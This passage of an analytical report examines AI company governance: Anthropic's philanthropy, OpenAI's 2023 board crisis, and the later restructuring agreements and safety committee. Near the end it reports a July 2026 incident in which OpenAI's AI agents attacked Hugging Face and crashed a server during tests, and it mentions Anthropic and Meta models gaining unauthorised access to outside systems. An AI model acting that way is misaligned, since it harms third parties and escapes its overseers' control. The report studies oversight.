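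Anthropic replies that its support for nonprofits is part of its purpose as a public benefit corporation. In an interview quoted in *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares* (Gamboa, 2026), Daniela Amodei said that this legal form helps outsiders hold the company to account. Outsiders can cite the company's stated purpose when they criticise it, but only shareholders can sue over it.

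The recipients mostly talk about practical help. Scott Burns, who runs a food bank in Texas, told Gamboa that Claude had already saved enough money to feed more people. Jennifer Blatz, whose education network StriveTogether will host two fellows, called AI "a tool – not the whole strategy".

A food bank is unlikely to expose a failed safety test, so donating to one buys Anthropic general goodwill but little protection from criticism over safety. Gifts to newsrooms, expert witnesses and organisations that test models are riskier, because the public relies on them to find out what AI companies are doing.

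### Safety groups and the wealth of AI staff

Many of those testers and researchers depend on donors who became rich from AI. Anthropic has matched early employees' donations at three to one, so a $100,000 donation could bring a charity $400,000. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's employees take part in donation matching. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that nonprofits are preparing to expand because of the donations that may follow the company's listing.

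Expected donations can influence an organisation before they arrive. A safety group that hopes for a large gift from Anthropic's staff next year has a reason to phrase its criticism gently now, even if no donor has asked it to.

But employees don't necessarily share their employer's interests. Pho and Waldron (2026) report in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* that OpenAI workers' political donations were closer to Anthropic's politics than to those of their own leaders. Tofel is much less worried about individual donors than about corporate grants, because there will be many donors with different motives. That variety offers less protection if most of the donors hold shares in the same company.

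METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Dario Amodei has proposed it as an outside evaluator. In a hostile post on X, Bass (2026) alleged that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" because it relies on funders whose wealth depends on Anthropic. By Bass's account, Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into a foundation, Good Ventures, where their value grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months.

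Even Bass's own account does not support that conclusion, because it describes money from a shareholder's foundation, not from Anthropic. METR's stated policy in 2025 was to take no payment from AI companies for evaluations, although it accepted free access to models and computing credits. If the rest of the account is right, there would still be a weaker conflict of interest, because an evaluator that published a devastating report could reduce its own funders' budget.

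That pressure did not keep safety groups quiet in the weeks around Anthropic's listing. The Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded in 2022 and 2023, published *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) the day before the shares began trading. It joined a public statement that accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that had helped to create it.

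One outspoken critic doesn't prove that money has no effect, because the public doesn't see when other groups soften their criticism. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has also advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, so the Center has a tie to the industry even though it is independent of Anthropic.

In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave funders a good reason to avoid supplying most of a group's budget: the group then becomes accountable mainly to them. A funder with Anthropic shares could provide only a small part of an evaluator's budget, or pay for several years in advance with no right to take the money back. The evaluator would then know that it could publish embarrassing findings and still pay its staff.

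## What happened when OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power in 2023?

On 17 November 2023, four OpenAI directors, including Helen Toner, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within five days the board agreed to take him back, and three of the four gave up their seats. The episode is the clearest test so far of whether a board with a public purpose can overrule an AI company's management, staff and investors at once.

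### The directors' legal position

OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the business through a wholly owned company, which managed both the partnership that investors had joined and the operating company beneath it. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) explain in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* that the directors owed their duties to the nonprofit in light of its charitable purposes. Investors and employees had signed agreements accepting this. The operating company's agreement warned that the company might never make a profit and advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

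Microsoft owned 49% of the operating company and had committed up to $13 billion, but it had no seat on the board. The directors also chose their own successors, so no investor could vote them out. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, find no legal duty that would have stopped them from harming investors for the sake of the mission.

The directors could also remove the chief executive. In the lawsuit Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable mission. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert, testified that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

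The board had six members. Altman and Greg Brockman, the chair, ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three did not work there: Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive, and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist. A majority was four, so the board could act over Altman and Brockman's opposition only if all the other members agreed.

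### The case against Altman

Sutskever supplied much of the evidence. He testified that he and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). When the outside directors asked him for screenshots, he sent them a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

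Sutskever testified that he had kept the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, 2025). Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared leaks. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati.

Toner testified that the directors dismissed Altman for "a pattern of behavior" concerning his honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than for any single reason (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). For example, the board learned of ChatGPT's release only after the fact. McCauley told the court that OpenAI's structure could work only if its leaders kept the board informed, and that the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them.

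Personal relations had also broken down. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have encouraged elsewhere. Altman complained to her that the paper could cause problems for OpenAI, which the Federal Trade Commission was investigating. Sutskever thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and testified that he had at one point supported asking her to leave the board.

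### Five days in November

At noon on Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him. They also took Brockman off the board, and he quit the company. They said in a public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this had made their job harder, but they gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. Microsoft got a few minutes' notice and said publicly that it remained committed to the partnership.

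By Saturday, Microsoft and a group of investors led by Thrive Capital were pressing for Altman's return. Besides any loyalty to Altman, employees had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of existing shares that valued the company at $86 billion. A 0.01% stake was worth $8.6 million at that price. The Information reported on Saturday that the dismissal had put the sale at risk. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

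OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would not survive without Altman. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". Toner answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Her answer had some legal basis, but her listeners' jobs and savings depended on the company. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that these were not among them.

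The directors also talked to Anthropic about a merger. Drew, in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, reports Sutskever's testimony that Anthropic at first expressed excitement. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner has disputed parts of his account, saying that she had not arranged the call with Anthropic and that the other directors had not favoured a merger.

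On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told employees that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join the company to lead a new AI research team, and that other OpenAI staff could follow them.

On Monday almost the whole company signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Fried and Reiter count 700 signatories among 770 employees, or 91%, while Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, count 730, or 95%. Sutskever and Murati both signed, and Sutskever posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

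The board decided on 21 November to rehire Altman. D'Angelo stayed as a director, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in 2024 because of antitrust concerns. Altman returned to the board in March 2024.

The letter was a poor measure of how far the staff trusted Altman. Murati signed it even though she had supplied the evidence against him. In 2026 she testified that he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he had sometimes deceived her (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Sutskever said he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed.

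### The review and the witnesses

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings but not the report itself.

According to the summary, WilmerHale concluded that the old board had described its reasons accurately and had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had hurried, without notifying important partners, making a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected his removal to ease the company's internal problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

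The most disputed finding is that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. Sutskever testified in 2026 that Altman's conduct was not conducive to creating safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas. McCauley said the directors doubted they could oversee the company just as the stakes for safety were about to rise.

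These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Toner wrote days after the crisis that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI down, and that the issue was whether they could supervise the company. A director can have no complaint about any particular product and still think that a chief executive who misleads the board makes future products more dangerous. WilmerHale's sentence may be accurate about particular products but leave out this broader concern. Readers can't check because OpenAI has kept the full report private. The committee that commissioned the report also belonged to a board that had reason to want the rehiring to look sound.

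Altman's account conflicts with the directors'. He testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reports. Those claims were about OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the verdict did not decide whether the directors had been right about Altman.

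### Why a valid power failed

The directors had legal control of OpenAI, but most of its value depended on employees who could leave. If everyone who signed the letter had gone to Microsoft, OpenAI would have kept between 40 and 70 employees. Microsoft, which had offered the staff jobs, was also OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power, so OpenAI depended on it more than on any other company. Resource dependence theory predicts that directors in that position will give way.

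Microsoft's job offer made the employees' threat to leave credible. Hundreds of researchers could join Altman there and have the computers to continue their research. If they had needed to look for work separately, they might have scattered or stayed. Nobody knows how many would have left, since signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs, but the directors could not have found out without risking the whole company.

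The board might have kept more of the staff's support if it had explained why it fired Sam Altman. Employees had to choose between a popular chief executive and a board that had accused him without giving details, and the memo that might have persuaded some of them stayed secret. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he "never got clarity" about what Altman had done, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*.

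### Did the profit motive win?

In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), Harvard Law School professor Roberto Tallarita uses the crisis to argue that unusual legal structures will struggle to restrain the profit motive. Matteo Gatti explains in a review for Jotwell that the argument rests on the markets for talent and capital. A rival can hire a company's people and use their knowledge without the company's constraints. Microsoft was about to acquire OpenAI in all but name by hiring its staff, without paying its shareholders. A company that bound itself perfectly to its mission would also raise less money than a competitor with vaguer commitments, so few founders will write strict rules.

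In *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose* (2024), Tallarita adds that insulating a board from investors doesn't ensure it will serve its mission. No contract can specify in advance when to dismiss a chief executive, so the result depends on who the directors are. He recommends that AI companies disclose as much as listed companies do, and give outsiders the power and a strong incentive to enforce the mission.

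Legal scholars call a company's slide from its social purpose towards profit "amoral drift". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) applied the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic. It described employees paid in shares as "superstakeholders", who will care more about profit than about the mission. OpenAI's staff, with a share sale pending, fit that description well. Aprill and her co-authors likewise thought the staff letter would have meant more if the signatories had not been about to sell shares.

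Other facts fit the idea of drift less well. Drift suggests that directors give up their purpose gradually, whereas these directors accepted the possible ruin of the company and lost within a week. Tallarita also thought the dismissal was about safety, but WilmerHale's findings and Toner's statement both contradict at least the simple version of that explanation. Money was not everyone's motive either. Sutskever, whose stake was worth about $7 billion by his own estimate in 2026, testified that he had not worried that weekend about losing his shares. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he had also started the process that put the shares at risk.

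Hwang and Lund read the letter in nearly the opposite way, as mission-minded employees stopping a misguided board. They argue that nonprofits can rely on committed staff to do the monitoring that shareholders do elsewhere. They contrast OpenAI with Amazon, which in 2018 refused the demands of more than 450 employees who objected to its selling facial recognition software to the police. But those employees were a tiny part of Amazon's workforce, while nine-tenths of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. That difference in scale may be enough to explain the different outcomes, regardless of the companies' legal forms.

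Hwang and Lund also wrote that the board had little more than "bruised egos" to justify its decision. That is hard to maintain after the 2026 testimony, in which two senior executives described a long pattern of deception. Employees could tell that losing Altman would hurt the company, but they had not seen this evidence when they signed and so could not judge whether he had misled its directors.

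### Did the directors make OpenAI less safe?

Fried and Reiter think such directors may do too much as well as too little. They call them "self-appointed mission guardians" because they don't answer to investors or anyone else, and nothing rewards them for serving the mission well. In their view, OpenAI's guardians caused "double trouble" by endangering investors and achieving the opposite of what they wanted. They identify only one other company whose guardians are as free of investors' control, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, and they find the same result there. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes the paper covers.

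In *Harvard Law: Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Gioino (2026) quotes Fried on the outcome at OpenAI. Fried says the directors thought Altman could not be trusted to lead a safe company, but he is "still there." The directors who cared about safety are gone, he adds, as are leading researchers who shared their concern.

The danger to investors passed, and by May 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion, about ten times its valuation in the share sale. But for one weekend, investors could have lost nearly everything they had put in, and someone deciding whether to fund a similar company would reasonably count that risk against it.

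The claim that the directors reduced safety is much less certain, because Fried and Reiter have to infer it mainly from who left. Sutskever and Murati both later founded competing companies. But Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for a long time, so he might have left even if the board had done nothing. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, gave the argument some support when she testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. She said OpenAI told her in late 2024 that it was dissolving her team, which prepared for the risks of AGI. But she had also watched the company shift from research to products over several years, which might have ended the team's work under the old board too.

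Fried and Reiter concede that the directors may have acted for reasons unrelated to safety. Even if they did, the dismissal failed to achieve what they wanted, because the chief executive they did not trust returned with more support than before, and the next board will remember what happened to these directors.

### Would a better-prepared board have won?

The main reply to these pessimistic readings is that the board's power was workable, but the directors used it badly. Sutskever, one of the directors, testified that the process was "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced". Nadella called it "amateur city".

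Some of the evidence was also thin. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of misrepresenting Kwon's opinion about whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed an internal safety review. Sutskever heard this from Murati and never asked Kwon. Two years later he admitted he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had learned that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

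A better-prepared board could have had outside lawyers check the memo, found a successor who would support the decision, and told Microsoft its reasons beforehand. It could also have waited until employees had sold their shares. If these steps had persuaded even half of the staff to stay, OpenAI would still have had 385 people and a business to run.

But the structure itself gave the directors reasons to hurry. They needed every vote they had, and they believed that Altman would stop the discussions if he heard of them. A proper inquiry would have meant interviewing his executives, who might well have told him. The directors also depended on Altman for information about the company, so the more he misled them, the harder it was to prove. Better execution would probably have improved their chances, but it would not have given OpenAI a second source of computing power by Monday.

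OpenAI's reforms in March 2024 mostly addressed the board's competence and access to information. The company added three directors who had run or advised large organisations, set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers and tightened its rules on conflicts of interest. A future board should therefore hear about problems sooner and handle them better, but the reforms don't stop staff from leaving.

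Because there has been only one such crisis, nobody can tell how much of the failure came from poor preparation and how much from how easily people and money could move. The crisis is also weak evidence about whether a board could delay a risky model. A two-month delay leaves employees with their jobs, their shares and their chief executive, so they have much less reason to revolt. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has since requested two delays, and neither set off a public revolt. A harder test would be a long delay that the chief executive opposed while a competitor took OpenAI's customers.

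## How did outsiders change OpenAI's restructuring, and have its concessions held?

Thirteen months after the board crisis, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business. Charities, former employees and Elon Musk opposed the change, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could legally hold it up. In May 2025, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. In October it accepted about 20 conditions (the restructuring agreements), which went further on safety than the May plan. In a detailed scorecard published in September 2026, campaigners marked none of the terms as clearly broken, but OpenAI keeps secret most of the evidence on whether the terms have made it more careful.

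### Three versions of the plan

On 27 December, OpenAI (2024) announced that its business would become a PBC and "run and control OpenAI's operations". The nonprofit would receive shares and spend the proceeds on charity in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said it needed the change to raise money. In 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI, but its rivals were now investing hundreds of billions, and investors wanted conventional shares. OpenAI also objected that its board could not directly consider the interests of the people financing it, although its founders had designed the old structure to work that way.

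Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the plan. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024), he worried that a rich nonprofit on the side would let the business become a "normal company".

On 5 May, OpenAI (2025) dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would control the new PBC, which would have the same mission. Investors would still get ordinary stock and the end of the profit cap. PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* reported that Taylor called the plan "extremely close" to the existing structure and that Sam Altman said investors were happy to keep funding the company.

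| Term | December 2024 | May 2025 | October 2025 | Who had pushed for the final term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the company's directors | Shareholders, with the nonprofit in a minority | The nonprofit | The nonprofit | Attorneys general, Not For Private Gain, former staff |
| How directors decide on safety | They balance the mission against other interests | They balance the mission against other interests | They consider only the mission | Attorneys general, Not For Private Gain |
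| Safety and Security Committee | No announced role | No announced role | Belongs to the nonprofit and can halt releases | Attorneys general |
| Directors on the nonprofit's board alone | No commitment | No commitment | Two within a year | Attorneys general |
| Nonprofit's stake | Reportedly about $30 billion | Large, but of undecided size | 26%, or about $130 billion, plus rights to more | Attorneys general |
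| Investors' returns | Ordinary shares | Ordinary shares, no cap | Ordinary shares, no cap | Investors |

OpenAI restored the nonprofit's control in May, but only later added the rule that directors must consider nothing but the mission when deciding safety questions. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to California ten days after the May announcement, still said that the company's directors would have to balance its mission, the people it affects and its shareholders. Taylor later wrote that OpenAI had made "several changes" because of its talks with the two attorneys general, and the safety rule was probably one of them.

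Some of OpenAI's concessions were smaller than they look. OpenAI had already named its mission as the new company's public benefit in its December 2024 announcement, but Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counts the company's adoption of the charitable mission as a gain, on the ground that OpenAI had not committed to it at that time. Much of the growth in the nonprofit's stake, from $30 billion to $130 billion, also came from OpenAI's rising valuation. The coalition puts the stake under discussion in January 2025 at between 9% and 19% of the company. At October's valuation of about $500 billion, the increase from that range to 26% was worth between $35 billion and $85 billion.

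### What gave the attorneys general leverage

The critics appealed mainly to the attorneys general, because those officials could stop the plan. Experts in law and AI, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees signed Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) in April. The letter relies on the law of charitable assets, under which a charity's directors must serve the purpose in its founding documents. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, rather than "the private gain of any person". Under the Delaware cases the letter cites, a charity has no legal power to do something that clearly threatens its purpose, even if directors with no conflict of interest have approved it.

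The coalition and OpenAI disagreed over whether the nonprofit could sell its control of the company. If the nonprofit only had to get a fair price, OpenAI could satisfy the law by giving it more shares. The coalition argued that selling control would be wrong at any price, because no sum could serve the nonprofit's purpose as well as control of a leading AI company.

In reply to a separate petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, OpenAI denied breaching any charitable trust. It wrote that when the nonprofit moved assets into the business in 2019, the nonprofit received a stake that matched an independent valuation. It argued that donations could not pay for the computing power AGI required, and that if OpenAI fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would build AGI instead. It also said the petitioners were echoing competitors who would gain from its downfall. The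 petitioners do not compete with OpenAI, though Musk's xAI does.

State officials could take this dispute to court, and the petitioners generally could not. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) cites a state law that makes the office responsible for supervising charitable assets, including those of charities incorporated elsewhere that operate in California. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

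OpenAI's investors unintentionally gave the attorneys general more leverage. OpenAI told California that its latest investments were conditional on it restructuring soon, and SoftBank could have withheld $10 billion if OpenAI did not. The attorneys general therefore did not need to be sure of winning a lawsuit, because OpenAI could have lost the money even if it won the case after two years.

### Would the letters have mattered without the law?

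OpenAI changed course within weeks of the open letter, and ProMarket's *OpenAI Abandons Move to For-Profit Status After Backlash* (2025) linked the two events. But Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened her review on 9 October 2024, six months before the letter and 11 weeks before OpenAI published its first plan, so the letter can't have prompted the review.

The parties also differ on who influenced the May plan. Jennings's office says OpenAI announced it after "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI thanked the attorneys general but said it had also listened to civic leaders. Each side has a reason to prefer its own account, since officials like to take credit for results and a company would rather seem to have listened than to have given in.

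Musk may have unintentionally helped keep OpenAI's nonprofit in control. The coalition's statement cites a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off an unwelcome takeover bid from him. If the report is right, OpenAI's directors already had their own reason to preserve the nonprofit's control two months before the open letter.

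The campaigners failed to keep the profit cap or to leave AGI, once built, for the nonprofit to govern. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged the attorneys general to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake, but in October they accepted a larger stake, along with conditions they had set. OpenAI conceded what the attorneys general were prepared to insist on. Without the attorneys general's legal power, the campaigners' letters would probably have done little more than embarrass OpenAI.

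The letters may still have influenced what the attorneys general insisted on. The coalition collected Altman's statements, including his 2023 testimony to Congress, which listed nonprofit control among OpenAI's safeguards. An official who approved the December plan would have had to explain why that safeguard no longer mattered. The coalition wrote again a week after the May announcement. It says the October terms met many of the concerns in that second letter, though the attorneys general might have reached the same terms without it.

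No court order in Musk's lawsuit forced any of these changes. A group of former employees filed a brief supporting his case, calling nonprofit control a "fundamental safeguard". But Musk v. Altman went to trial only in 2026, after the restructuring was complete, and Musk lost. The testimony was the most useful result of the trial for outsiders, and it is the source of nearly everything the public knows about how often the Safety and Security Committee has intervened.

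### The terms that could change a decision

Suppose again that a model has failed a safety test while a competitor prepares to launch. Directors of most PBCs can weigh the lost sales against the benefit of waiting, but OpenAI's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests. This gives directors who want to wait a strong defence against angry investors.

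The rule does less to restrain directors who want to launch. They can argue that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead and so harm the mission. OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, supports this argument by saying that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affects society. A director who sincerely believes the argument would choose the same launch date as one who wants more sales, so an outsider could rarely prove that a director had broken the rule.

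OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety and security issue either. The coalition regrets that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where the company's interests and the public's may also conflict.

The mission's wording is another difficulty. Fortune (2026) compared OpenAI's filings and reported that it had dropped safety from its mission statement. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, said it would therefore "be hard to hold their boards accountable" for safety. The change did not necessarily break the agreements, which protect the mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. The coalition's 2025 letter had already quoted the core of that text, with no mention of safety. An attorney general who wanted to enforce the rule could instead cite the Charter, which the company must publish and which includes long-term safety among its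 principles.

In the Charter, OpenAI also promises that if a careful project is close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and help it. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, and the coalition concludes that it is not legally binding.

#### The committee's powers

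The Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. It also has a right to approve the company's safety and security actions in developing and deploying models. The exact scope of that right depends on a contract and a board resolution from September 2024, neither of which OpenAI has published.

The committee already had these powers, and the attorneys general preserved them. California's text states that the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt releases. The concession matters mainly in comparison with the December 2024 plan, which would have left the nonprofit, and therefore its committee, with no control over the company.

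The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, but may attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors receive. However, this clause does not entitle the chair to hear about a failed test if managers have not told the directors about it.

#### Choosing and removing directors

The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors. Shareholders with two-thirds of the votes can also remove directors, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If each share carries one vote, removing a director the Foundation supports would take about 90% of the shares it doesn't own. Microsoft, with 27% of the company, could block the attempt by siding with the Foundation. A stock market listing would reduce that protection if it diluted the Foundation's stake.

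The greater weakness is that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The Foundation could dismiss company directors who voted for a reckless decision only if most of its own directors agreed, and most of them would be judging their own conduct. The agreements require directors who serve on both boards to take a yearly course on their separate duties. They also require at least two Foundation directors to stay off the company's board, but two are too few to outvote the other nine.

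#### Who can enforce the terms

If OpenAI broke its agreement with California, the attorney general could sue the company in San Francisco Superior Court. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter, and members of a committee of the nonprofit's board must be available twice a year. These meetings may influence OpenAI more than the threat of a lawsuit does, but both sides keep the discussions private.

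The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to sell control of the company or to weaken its own right to choose directors. The agreement does not let the state veto these changes, so the attorney general would have to go to court to stop them. Jennings told the *Financial Times* that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

### What the committee has done

The best evidence that the committee's powers are real is still the testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter. Not For Private Gain, citing the trial transcript, reports that he told the court in May 2026 about two formally requested delays and said nobody had resisted them.

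This does not show that the agreements caused either delay. The committee has had its authority since at least September 2024, and the dates of the delays aren't public, so both may have come before the restructuring. Managers may not have resisted because they respect the committee, or because it asked for delays only when they were willing to wait. Evidence that the committee had held back a model over Altman's objections would be far more convincing.

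The committee consists of part-time directors. The Foundation has hired staff to make grants, but Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone at the Foundation oversees the company full-time. Taylor described a similar division of labour in his trial testimony, saying that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and calling the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

A shortage of staff would be partly the nonprofit's own choice. The agreements require the company to provide, for free, the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The board could therefore ask for ten engineers to check the company's safety tests, and the company would have to provide them if the request was reasonable. But nine of the board's 11 members also have to worry about the company's budget and launch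 dates.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked there in its early years, only to the Foundation's board. The Foundation then had two directors who didn't also serve the company. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard that critics published around the agreements' first anniversary, accepts that the appointment met the requirement. It calls the timing "last minute", although by its own count OpenAI still had six weeks left.

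Under California's text, a "current" director of the nonprofit will serve only on the nonprofit's board. This could mean that someone already on both boards in October 2025 would leave the company's, a possibility the scorecard doesn't address. Delaware's summary requires only two directors who are not on the company's board, and Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies that.

The agreements probably explain why OpenAI added such a director, since it had to do so by late October, but not why it chose Christiano, a well-known safety researcher. The two directors it appointed in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run financial companies that are OpenAI customers, and each joined both boards. Between those appointments and Christiano's, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company. The *Report Card* suggests that his appointment was a public relations move. Even if it was,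 Christiano now has a vote and can question the company's safety staff with some authority.

### The July 2026 incident as a test

The agreements' hardest test so far came when OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 AI agents took part. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

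OpenAI's staff let the suspicious evaluation continue in late June. They had another chance to stop on 4 July, when the agents crashed an internal server, but the company repaired the fault and resumed its cyberattack tests three days later. The committee had power over that decision even though no release was at stake, because its remit includes safety in the development of models.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee took part in that decision. If the committee was not told, it could not use its powers, and OpenAI may have ignored its right of approval, depending on the terms of the unpublished contract. If the committee knew and let the tests resume, its judgement was at fault. OpenAI would most clearly have broken the agreements by resuming the tests against the committee's wishes, but there is no evidence that it did.

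OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident. This is a proper role, but if the committee knew about the earlier warnings, it would be reviewing its own conduct.

Models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, after staff accidentally failed to isolate them properly. Neither company is party to OpenAI's agreements, so OpenAI's incident alone doesn't show that its structure is worse than theirs, only that the structure did not prevent the kind of failure its supporters hoped it would catch. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's case arguably the most serious of the three.

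### Scorecards from critics, and OpenAI's account

Both scorecards come from campaigners. Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring and still regards it as a loss for the public. In September 2026 it nevertheless rated OpenAI as compliant with five of 20 terms and presumed compliance with another eight. It found one term partly met, one impossible to judge and two not yet due. Christiano's appointment has since settled one of those last two.

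They marked three terms as "potentially noncompliant": the rule that directors consider only the mission when deciding on safety, the term on the nonprofit's resources, and the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent. The doubt about the safety rule rests largely on the Hugging Face incident. That incident is weak evidence of noncompliance, because directors who consider only the mission can still fail to foresee an attack. Notes of their discussions would be better evidence.

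The evidence of conflicts of interest is firmer. In its 2025 letter to California, OpenAI named Taylor and Adam D'Angelo as independent directors. According to the *Report Card*, D'Angelo owns shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also own shares in Cerebras. Taylor runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI. None of this proves that anyone voted for personal gain. But the agreements let the company's board decide whether a director's outside interests could compromise their judgement, so OpenAI can formally meet the independence requirement without satisfying its critics.

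The *Report Card* is harsher than Not For Private Gain and less exact. The agreements oblige the company to provide what the nonprofit reasonably requires, and they set no minimum number of staff for the committee, but the *Report Card* states that they require the Foundation to staff the committee properly.

OpenAI's account is much more favourable. When the restructuring was complete, Taylor described it as the strongest "mission-focused governance in the industry". OpenAI can point to some burdensome or awkward steps it has taken since then. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, rated OpenAI's Astra model at the "critical" level for cyberattacks, which requires stronger safeguards and which the company had never assigned before. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would examine OpenAI's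 models and safeguards from inside the company.

These steps are evidence that OpenAI takes some risks seriously, but much weaker evidence that the restructuring agreements work. OpenAI has not said that the committee ordered the steps, and managers had good reasons to act without an order after such a public failure, with several governments asking questions.

### The missing report and the investigations

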